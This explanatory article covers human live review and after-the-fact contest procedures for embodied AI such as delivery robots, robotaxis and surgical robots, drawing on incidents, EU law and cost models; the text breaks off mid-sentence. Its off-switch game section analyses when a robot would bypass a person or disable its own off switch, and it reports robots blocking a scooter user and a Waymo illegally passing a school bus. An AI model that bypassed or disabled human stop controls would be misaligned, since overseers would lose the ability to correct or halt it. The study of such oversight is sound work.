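# Human review and contest procedures for decisions by embodied AI systems

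## What is reviewed, by whom, and at what moment

Embodied AI systems sense and act in the physical world through a body such as a car, robot or drone. Their decisions can injure people or block their way, and two safeguards involve human review. Live review, which engineers often call "human in the loop", lets a person approve, change or stop an action before or while the machine takes it. A contest procedure lets someone affected by the action have it re-examined afterwards by a person with no stake in defending it.

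A collision on a sidewalk in West Hollywood, California, shows who the parties are. On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter when a food-delivery robot kept swerving into his path and then braked, and he ran into it. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), Serve Robotics, the company behind the robot, investigated and found that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". Then, as Chaney sped up to get round it, the robot sensed a person nearby and stopped completely, which Serve regards as its fail-safe state. Chaney said his scooter had malfunctioned ever since.

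The system here is the robot and its software. Serve is both its manufacturer and its operator, meaning the organisation that runs it in service. Different companies often hold these roles. In Jersey City, New Jersey, the delivery platform Uber Eats and the robot company Avride run a pilot together. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center records that in October 2025 a robot from that pilot collided with a cyclist in a bike lane, who suffered a concussion and a broken clavicle. Anyone with a complaint there must first work out which company to address. One incident can also involve two operators. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 881* describes a reported collision in December 2024 between a driverless Waymo taxi and a Serve robot.

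Chaney is the affected person. The term covers anyone whose body, property, movement or access was affected by the action, including people who have no contract with the operator. Within days of his collision, someone filmed another Serve robot blocking a fire truck in Hollywood. Anyone waiting for that truck was also affected, and may never have learned why it was late.

A live reviewer is a person who can approve or stop a robot's movement as it happens. A reviewer is a person or body that decides challenges, which are requests by or for an affected person to re-examine an action already taken. News reports of the West Hollywood case mention neither a live reviewer nor a reviewer. Serve examined its own robot and announced the result. The public argued over Chaney's video, which passed 26 million views in under two weeks and led to death threats against him.

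### The machines in service

Researchers define embodied AI slightly differently. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action, and concede that the term is partly a marketing device for distinguishing recent products from older robotics. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) includes industrial robots, autonomous mobile systems and humanoids. The wider definition is more useful for human review because older software can cause the same injuries as newer software.

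Conventional industrial robots make up most of the machines for which good figures exist. China installed 295,045 of them in 2024, or 54% of world demand, by Liu's account, while robots that run on general-purpose AI models remain largely in research, pilots or early commercial use. Pedestrians encounter these machines in sidewalk delivery. Serve had 500 robots in 40 Los Angeles neighbourhoods by August 2026, and its hospital robot was in use at several medical institutions in Los Angeles and Chicago, according to CFi.CN's Chinese financial news item *Serve Robotics携手Grubhub拓展机器人配送* (2026). GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* puts the Chicago delivery fleets of Serve and its rival Coco at about 100 robots. In December 2026 Serve began deliveries in three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, as CBS News reported in *Serve Robotics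 expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

Driverless cars have so far mostly been taxis in company fleets, which makes the operator easy to identify, but that may change. In November 2026 Tesla was taking pre-orders for its Cybercab from selected private buyers, according to an item on Newsroom America. The owner, manufacturer and remote support provider of a private car could be three different parties, and it is not obvious which of them a pedestrian hit by the car should treat as the operator.

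### Before, during and after

Approval before an action can prevent the harm. It suits actions that come one at a time and can wait for an answer, such as a surgical robot's incision. It cannot cover the many small steering choices a sidewalk robot makes, because a person who approved each one would in effect be driving. Approval is also limited by what the approver can foresee. Someone at Serve could have approved the route along that West Hollywood sidewalk without knowing how the robot would behave when it met a scooter.

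Interruption can cut short the harm from an action already under way, provided that somebody is watching, understands what is going wrong and has time to act. Time is usually the scarcest of these. If a remote worker needs 1.5 seconds to notice a fault and press a button, a scooter moving at 2 metres per second covers 3 metres in that interval, before any network delay. Interruption also assumes that stopping is safe, but in Chaney's case the stop led directly to the collision. A stationary robot can also be the whole problem. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reports that several Coco robots blocked a path in September 2026 in front of a runner, who could presumably go round them, though a wheelchair user might not have been able to.

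Review after a robot has acted comes too late to prevent harm in that case, but it gives the reviewer time to examine evidence no one could see in the moment, such as sensor data, the software version, and messages between the robot and staff. A reviewer with the right powers can find that the action was wrong, order compensation, and require a change. Because robots in a fleet commonly share software, one correction can reach all of them, so a well-founded challenge may prevent more harm than stopping one robot in time. This depends on the affected person knowing that there is something to challenge, and on the evidence being kept until someone asks for it. It also depends on who decides, because an operator that reviews its own robot's actions has a conflict of interest.

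### How a collision differs from a refused loan

Most writing about challenges to automated decisions concerns loans, jobs or welfare benefits. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can grant it next month, but a successful challenge cannot undo a broken clavicle. It can only compensate the injured person and protect the next one. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) notes that only embodied systems can directly cause physical harm, and Perlo and colleagues warn that a biased robot's mistakes can be immediate and irreversible where a biased program's might not be. The difference is one of degree, since a refused loan can lead to a family losing its home, while a blocked sidewalk may clear within a minute.

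The loan applicant also chose to deal with the bank, and her contract or application gives her somewhere to send complaints. Chaney, by contrast, said he "just wanted to get from one place to another". According to a police report that 404 Media obtained, a Starship delivery robot at Arizona State University abruptly changed direction and knocked over a university employee, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. The company offered her its insurance information and promo codes for its food deliveries. Promo codes are a remedy for customers, but whether she was a customer had no bearing on the accident.

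A loan applicant can prove her income with payslips. A bystander has a memory of a few seconds and perhaps a phone video, while the operator has the camera footage and the logs. Although Chaney had video, his account and Serve's do not quite match. In Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*, he says that the robot backed into him after he hit it. In Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025), Serve says that the robot tried to yield the right of way and then came to a full stop. Serve holds the robot's logs, which would probably show whether its wheels turned backwards. Operators sometimes release such material. 404 Media reported that Serve gave footage from one of its robots to the Los Angeles police in 2023. But an injured pedestrian whose request is refused may have to sue to see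 it.

The effect of access to evidence is hard to measure, but *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives some indication. It collects 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in fields such as employment, housing, credit and criminal justice. Among the cases that had ended, challengers who obtained at least partial access to the evidence won 101 of 109, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. The second group is tiny, Stewart coded every case himself, and he attributes the gap largely to selection, since people with strong cases are more likely to get as far as the evidence. The study does not cover robotics, but a bystander to a robot's mistake starts with much less access to the evidence than a loan applicant does.

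### The legal right to contest

The best-known right to challenge an automated decision is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) traces Article 22 back through Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive to a French law of 1978. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) lists four conditions for the rule to apply: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, the processing is of data, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. When all four are met, the law forbids the decision unless an exception applies. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest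 the outcome.

The law does not specify how these rights relate to each other. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) points out that if a person can invoke the right to contest separately from the others, a company could respond with a second, fully automated decision.

For a long time, few people expected much from the legal rules on automated decisions. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) calls the 1995 version of Article 22 a "dead letter" and suggests that Article 22 itself may plausibly see little use. That forecast now looks too pessimistic. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million because its software suspended drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 with no human review to catch mistakes (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Uber says it dropped the policies years ago and will appeal. The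 fine concerned access to an account, which is much more like a refused loan than a collision.

Article 22 itself may change. The European Commission proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. An early draft from the Council, where the member states' governments sit, appeared to drop that rewrite, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced an agreed position on the wider package on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but it still has to negotiate with the European Parliament.

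Other jurisdictions have adopted versions of the idea. Brazil's 2018 data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions, and the Council of Europe wrote a related right into its amended data protection convention. The United Kingdom's test is now whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". *The right to human decision* also reports endorsements from the African Union, Canada, China, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay, but many of these are in ethics guidelines, which do not by themselves give anyone a place to file a challenge. The paper separates a right to contest an AI decision before a human, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a right to keep machines out of certain decisions entirely. Opting out makes little sense on a sidewalk, because a pedestrian cannot ask that only human couriers come past.

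Kaminski and Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that individuals in the United States need a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to the audits, impact assessments and other system-wide tools that US proposals had concentrated on. They model this right on due process, the principle that someone facing a serious decision should get notice and a fair hearing. They sort possible designs along two axes, from rules to standards and from procedure to substance. A rule might require an answer within 30 days, while a standard might require one within a reasonable time. A procedural design sets out how to contest a robot's conduct, while a substantive one also defines what conduct is wrong, such as leaving too little room for a wheelchair. Combining the axes gives four archetypes, which they illustrate with the GDPR and with schemes for online copyright, disputed credit card charges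 and the removal of search results.

None of those examples involves a moving machine, and sidewalk robots show the limits of a right to contest that only individuals hold. If a robot's software handles mobility scooters badly, every scooter user on its route has the same grievance. Chaney asked Serve for an accessibility council. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes a stronger measure, a group right to contest AI systems.

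In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq noted that no jurisdiction had precisely defined such a right. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he concludes that the justifications for it fail and that people should instead have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. This is a serious objection to adding a human reviewer only for show. It has less force against human re-examination of a disputed collision, where someone must weigh conflicting accounts and the machine's reading of the scene is in dispute.

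### Whether the right reaches a robot's physical act

*Transparent, Explainable, and Accountable AI for Robotics* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) examines whether the GDPR's safeguards cover what robots do and finds no clear answer. The question is still unsettled, and each of the four conditions in Article 22 is somewhat hard to apply to robots.

A robot's swerve may not be a "decision" in the legal sense, since the robot adjusts its course continually. Classifying a visitor as a threat, as a security robot might, fits the word far better. The GDPR also applies only where a decision uses personal data, as *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) stresses. A camera image of Chaney's face is personal data, but a robot that registers only an obstacle two metres ahead may not be processing any data about him.

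Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. Wachter and colleagues observe that people are reluctant to take humans out of the loop in high-risk areas such as transport, and that a human's presence could stop a decision from counting as solely automated. Live review would then remove the right to challenge the decision later. The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that, under the ruling, a decision can count as automated if the machine's output was decisive, even when the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. By that reasoning, a robot's swerve would probably still fall under Article 22 if a remote worker was nominally supervising the robot and did nothing.

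European regulators read a "similarly significant" effect as an equivalent impact on a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices. A broken clavicle seems to qualify. Waiting behind a robot for half a minute probably does not, though the delays add up for someone who meets robots on every trip.

Suppose a court found all four conditions met. The rights to human intervention and to contest apply to decisions based on a contract or explicit consent, but a bystander has no contract with the operator and has not given explicit consent. The remaining exception covers decisions authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards. Read literally, Article 22 would therefore forbid a robot's decisions about bystanders, the people most exposed to these machines, unless another statute allowed those decisions and supplied the procedure for challenging them. Courts seem unlikely to outlaw delivery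 robots on that basis. A dependable way for bystanders to challenge a robot's act will more likely come from traffic law, product safety law or the permits that cities issue to operators.

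## Choosing which physical actions need a human decision

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 driverless taxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. These agents advise the vehicles from elsewhere but do not steer or brake. With one agent for every 43 cars, Waymo could not have a person approve each lane change. An operator therefore has to choose which actions need a person's approval, which ones a person can interrupt, and which ones nobody examines unless something goes wrong.

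### Why involve a person at all

Later review cannot undo a permanent injury. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the European Commission to consider how reversible the harm would be when deciding which kinds of machine need special checks before sale. The Commission must also weigh how severe the harm would be, how many people it could reach, how long they are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. Avoiding harm is hard for bystanders, who often learn that a machine is there only when it is already close.

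Machines also make mistakes that people would not. *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) describes a neural network that correctly labelled a picture of a school bus, but labelled it an ostrich after researchers altered a few pixels. Another system classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Researchers constructed both examples deliberately, so neither shows how often such errors would happen on an ordinary street, but anyone looking at the objects would have caught the error.

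Such errors are harder to rule out when a robot's surroundings change unpredictably. ROBODOC, an orthopaedic robot, mills bone, which is rigid enough to measure in advance. STAR, an experimental robot that stitches intestines, works on soft tissue that shifts with breathing and blood flow. A surgeon chooses and supervises the task in both cases, but Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that supervising STAR is more demanding. An operator that considers only a machine's autonomy, and not its surroundings, will probably choose the wrong level of review.

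Another reason to require a human decision is that it makes someone responsible for the outcome. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the commander, the manufacturer and the programmers can each point to their limited role and to the system's unpredictability. International criminal law usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and possibly nobody had any of these. In surgery, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest, a surgeon who neglected her supervision might be liable for harm she could have prevented, while one who supervised properly could direct the claim at others. This only works if the supervision was real. Blaming a remote worker who had two seconds to decide and a frozen video feed would make that worker a scapegoat.

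Some people also argue that, however well a machine performs, human dignity requires a person to make decisions affecting someone's life, body or property, because someone facing a machine cannot appeal to shared humanity. Taken literally, this would forbid a driverless taxi from choosing when to brake near a pedestrian, which few people would accept. The argument is much more convincing for intentional force, as when a weapon selects a person as a target and fires, than for a car hitting a pedestrian it did not target.

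Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that such weapons may aim more accurately than soldiers and can hold fire longer because they don't need to protect themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that these defenders count only battlefield results and leave out the spread of the weapons to oppressive regimes and terrorists, a new arms race, and fighting too fast for people to follow. They adapt a five-level scale from Noel Sharkey. At the top level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, software suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack. At the fourth, software selects the target and attacks, but a person can abort. At the lowest, nobody intervenes after activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the top two levels the default, so a person's approval of a target that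 software has picked would not normally be enough. Their main exception is defence against incoming missiles and projectiles.

States have not made this law. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026). The forum decides by consensus, so one country can block a text. On 24 November, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

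### The off-switch game

A person can stop a machine only if the machine leaves the means of stopping it intact. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a robot built to serve someone would have reason to do so. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth U to her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to either let it proceed, for U, or switch it off, for 0. The robot's goal is to maximise value for her, but it is uncertain about U and has only a probability for each possible value.

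Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. If she knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore gains 6 by leaving the switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any set of probabilities. With a rational person, the gain from waiting over the best alternative is the smaller of two quantities: the expected benefit from good actions, E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), and the expected loss from bad ones, E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0). In the example these are 7 and 6. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The robot learns from her decision whether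 U is positive and loses nothing by waiting for it.

The result holds only if the robot is uncertain about U and the human's choice depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and shutting down, which cannot exceed the better of the two. If the robot were certain of U, it would learn nothing from her choice and could at best lose nothing by waiting.

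The gain from waiting shrinks when people make mistakes. If the person in the example chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which beats acting at once if e is below 46%. When the robot is more confident, the person must be more accurate for waiting to be better. With a 98% chance of +10 and a 2% chance of −20, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so she has to be wrong less than 4% of the time.

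The paper's own model of error is more realistic, because the person errs mostly when little is at stake. For a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how quickly she becomes more likely to permit the action as it gets better for her, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value her interventions add because they are informed, and the second is the loss they would cause if they were random. The first term shrinks when her judgment is poor or when the robot is nearly sure of its guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

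*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result: when the person's rationality is limited, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty does not guarantee that it will. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their result as a fine balance, because too much certainty weakens the robot's reason to defer to an irrational person, and too little makes it too inefficient to be useful.

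By contrast, a commercial robot, such as a delivery robot, stops on command because engineers gave it a stop function, regardless of its estimate of anyone's preferences. The narrower lesson for operators is that a system should refer a question to a person when it is unsure and the person is likely to know better. The game also assumes that waiting has no consequences, which is false on a road.

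### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and H the harm if it goes ahead. A reviewer identifies a share d of wrong actions, the catch rate, so a review prevents harm worth pdH on average. Each review costs C. The reviewer will also stop a share f of sound actions by mistake, with a loss of B each time, which adds an average cost of (1 − p)fB. Review pays when

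pdH > C + (1 − p)fB,

which rearranges to

p > (C + fB) / (dH + fB).

As an illustration, suppose a review costs $2, the reviewer wrongly stops 5% of sound actions at a loss of $20 each, the catch rate is 60%, and the harm is $50,000. The threshold is then 3 / 30,001, or about 1 in 10,000. The table shows how the threshold changes with the catch rate and the harm.

| Catch rate | Harm of $500 | Harm of $50,000 | Harm of $5 million |
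|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 90% | 1 in 150 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |

Harm matters far more than the catch rate here because it varies over a much wider range. It is worth having even a mediocre reviewer check an action that could kill someone, but not worth having an excellent one check a robot that might scuff a parcel. If C is larger than dH, the threshold rises above 1 and review is never worthwhile.

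The loss from a mistaken stop, B, deserves more attention than it usually gets. A late dinner might be a $20 loss. If the stop leaves a car in a live traffic lane or makes a robot brake in front of a mobility scooter, B could be $2,000, and the threshold in the main example rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 300. A review that looked sensible with the smaller loss can then make things worse.

Estimating p is the hard part. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, an operator needs roughly 30,000 comparable actions without an error, and a major software update makes the old count less relevant. The system's own confidence score is a risky substitute because it may be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where review is supposed to help. It seems safer to set thresholds for whole categories of action, such as crossing a road with a failed traffic light, and to treat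 a category with little data as if p were high.

### What a money figure leaves out

Valuing an injury at $50,000 makes the calculation possible but hides several kinds of unfairness. The operator saves the cost of a review while a bystander suffers the injury, so skipping the review can be unfair to the bystander even if it looks efficient overall. If the figure comes from past compensation, which often reflects lost earnings, the formula would protect a surgeon better than a retired cleaner. Averages also hide repeated harm to the same people. A delay valued at $5 for most pedestrians may be a daily obstacle for someone in a wheelchair.

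The formula has no term for responsibility or dignity either, so it cannot determine whether software may choose a human target. It is better used to justify adding review than omitting it. An operator could require approval for certain irreversible acts regardless of the formula's result, and use the threshold for everything else.

### How far a car travels while someone decides

A reviewer's catch rate means little if the answer arrives too late. A car at 35 mph covers 15.6 metres a second. If a remote worker needs five seconds to understand the scene and decide, and the network delay is 150 milliseconds each way, the exchange takes 5.3 seconds and the car travels about 83 metres. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, it travels about 86 metres.

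Waymo gave those delays for its US and overseas remote staff, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven US companies. The last column below applies the same five-second decision to each company's figures.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, average | 100–140 ms | 81–83 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 94 m |
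| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | 83 m |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | 86 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 84 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | 84 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 89 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figures given | – |

Markey's office treats the spread in delays as a serious safety risk and criticises Waymo's overseas staffing in particular. On these numbers, the vehicle travels about three metres further because of the overseas link, and 78 metres while the person decides. Cutting the decision time from five seconds to four would save five times as much distance as moving every overseas worker to the United States. Delay matters more when somebody is driving the vehicle remotely, and research cited by Markey's office suggests that 300 milliseconds can be dangerous in that case. Tesla said its remote staff can take control and drive at up to 10 mph. The office found no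 research or federal standard that identifies a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

Speed is easier to change. At 5 mph, a car travels only 12 metres during the same 5.3-second exchange, and a stationary car can wait for as long as the surrounding traffic allows. A car that slows down automatically when its confidence in a decision drops therefore gives a human more time to decide.

The machine also needs a fallback if no answer comes. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition when they cannot contact a remote worker in time. This is the safest stable state a machine can reach unaided, which for a car is typically a stop at the roadside. It is a sensible default, but the office points out that it depends on the car being able to get off the road without help. The right state also depends on the machine. A drone cannot simply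 stop its motors, and freezing a surgical robot with a needle in the tissue only postpones the problem. A sidewalk robot should probably stop where a wheelchair can still get past.

### The case against live review

The most persuasive objection to requiring a human decision comes from emergencies. If a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead, a car at 35 mph reaches her in 1.3 seconds. A hard stop on a dry road takes roughly 17 metres, so the car might just avoid her if it brakes almost instantly, but not if it first waits for a person to decide.

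Critics can add that people are often the weaker part of the system. Reviewers get tired, misread video, and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. A Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. In tests on pig tissue, STAR beat expert surgeons on several measures of suturing. Waymo publishes comparisons in which its taxis have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If a machine is already safer than a person, requiring a human decision seems likely to reduce safety.

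The emergency argument is right, and nobody should have to approve emergency braking. The crash comparisons are between Waymo's cars with help from remote staff and people driving alone, so they cannot show how the cars would do without that help. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote workers intervene. As a rough upper limit, Waymo's 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or fewer than three per car, if each request took 30 seconds and the agents never paused. That limit is consistent with very rare help or with help on most trips.

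A low average crash rate also does not show what happens in the unusual cases that reach a person. An informative study would look at situations in which a car requested help, and compare outcomes when a person answered with outcomes when the car fell back on its minimal risk condition. The companies have the data to attempt this, but until someone publishes such a comparison, the arguments for and against remote help in unusual situations rest mainly on the reasoning above.

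### Approval, a stop control or later review

Prior approval is worth requiring when an action can wait for an answer, could cause serious or irreversible harm, and depends on something a person can judge better than the machine. A surgical robot's incision meets these conditions. A stationary robotaxi's response to a police officer's hand signals might too, as might a care robot's lifting of a frail patient in an unfamiliar position. Intentional force against people should require at least prior approval, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would also have a person choose the target. If no answer comes, the machine should not act.

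A stop control suits an action that takes many seconds while someone is watching, such as milling bone or moving a robot arm near a worker. Operators also need a stop control for the whole fleet. A remote worker may be too late to stop the first car that misreads a new type of road barrier, but she can keep the next hundred from driving towards it. If the connection fails, the machine should move to its minimal risk condition.

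Emergency braking, steering corrections and the choice of a gap in traffic can only be reviewed afterwards, however serious the possible harm. When the network delay plus the time a person needs to decide exceeds the time available, a reviewer can't stop any errors. Minor and reversible actions also belong under later review, because checking each one beforehand takes more effort than it saves. An operator that relies on later review for dangerous actions needs more rigorous testing before release and investigation afterwards, since these are the only safeguards left.

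### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output, and stop it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The article does not require human approval of every action, so a stop control can be enough where it works in practice.

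In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and coverage of Article 14 of the AI Act. The article applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Most embodied systems are products, but the Omnibus removed machinery from the group to which Article 14 applies directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

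The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. It already contains a supervision requirement for autonomous mobile machines, which would probably include sidewalk robots. According to HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, a supervisor must be able to receive information from such a machine remotely, and the function is a means of stopping it safely from a distance. A delivery robot may therefore have to meet this requirement for about eighteen months before the new ones modelled on Article 14 apply.

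The new requirements apply to software only if it affects safety. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Serve's software for predicting what pedestrians will do would presumably be covered, while a program that only estimates delivery times would not.

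Driverless cars fall outside most of these rules. The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles, along with weapons and machinery designed for military or police purposes, and the AI Act leaves cars largely to vehicle approval law. Surgical robots come under medical device law, so from August 2028 Article 14 of the AI Act should apply directly to those classed as high-risk. However, the Commission can limit the article's requirements if it finds that medical device law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

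## Running live review so that the human can catch errors

Live review is meant to catch a machine's mistakes, but a human reviewer can also introduce one. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a question about it to a remote agent. The agent answered wrongly, and the taxi then drove past the bus.

### The school bus in Austin

In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not regulate companies, published a preliminary account titled *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus was picking up students in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes each way and no divider. Its red lights were flashing and both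 stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, which is illegal in Texas, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody crashed. Waymo had recalled its software over the same behaviour about a month earlier.

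That sequence is fairly well established because it rests on video, but the reasons for it are not. NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause, and its account leaves out why the car sent the question, what the agent saw, how long the agent took, and whether the screen had any options besides yes and no. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the passing cars prompted the question, but NTSB gives only the order of events.

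Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had left the agent with outdated information. Both questions are fair, though the agent was in Michigan and not at one of Waymo's overseas sites. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and cautions in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* against guessing at the root cause before then. The weaknesses below may or may not have contributed in Austin, but any operator could have them.

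### The question and the answers on offer

The Austin prompt combined two questions, whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that the agent saw some other vehicle, a school bus with its signals off, or a school bus whose signals were hard to see. The prompt also didn't include what the car would do with the answer. An agent might answer more carefully if the screen showed "If you answer no, the car will drive past the bus."

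A yes-or-no question also gives the agent no way to report doubt, which matters a great deal when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that passing an active school bus is L times as bad as waiting needlessly behind an inactive one. The car should then move only if the chance that the signals are active is below 1 / (1 + L), or about 0.1% if L is 1,000. An agent who is 95% sure that the signals are off would naturally answer "No", but the car should stay where it is because the remaining 5% chance is far above that threshold. A third button, "can't tell", would let the agent report the doubt, and the car could respond by waiting and sending a fresh view.

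The third button, "can't tell", has to be as easy to press as the other two. If it opens a form, agents will probably learn to guess instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

### The view and the time allowed

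A flashing light can be dark in any single frame, so a still image is poor evidence that a bus's lights are off. A few seconds of video would be better, and a replay of the moment when the car decided to stop would be better still. In Austin, three cars had just driven through the lane between the Waymo and the bus, and could have blocked the view of the stop arms. They may also have misled anyone watching, because someone who sees several cars pass a bus might reasonably assume it isn't loading.

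Operators give their agents different amounts of context, according to the replies to Senator Markey from Aurora (2026), Waymo, Zoox and other companies. Zoox writes that its remote staff can see and hear what the car does and can also see its planned actions. Waymo writes that its agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission time, and that it scores them on correctness and handling time.

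Scoring agents on speed makes sense when a car is blocking a junction. But a car that has stopped for a school bus can wait until the bus folds in its stop arms and leaves, so answering in four seconds instead of twenty gains almost nothing. An operator could stop counting handling time for such questions, and the only drawback would be a slightly longer queue.

### Silence and bad advice

When nobody answers a vehicle's request for help, the vehicle can fall back on its minimal risk condition, as Aurora says its driverless trucks would. But according to Waymo's letter, its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent replies. That is harmless when a car is working out how to get round a parked van, but a car that has asked for help with a school bus should not set off merely because nobody has replied.

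All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office argues that what happened in Austin casts doubt on this. The companies may well be right about unsafe paths, because a car can check a suggested path against its own sensors. Waymo says its system is designed to refuse such paths, and gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Checking a human's answer to a question is much harder when the car asked because its own reading was uncertain.

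It could still weigh the answer against that reading. Suppose the car put the chance of active signals at 60%, and agents answer this question correctly 95% of the time whichever answer is true. After one "No", the chance is

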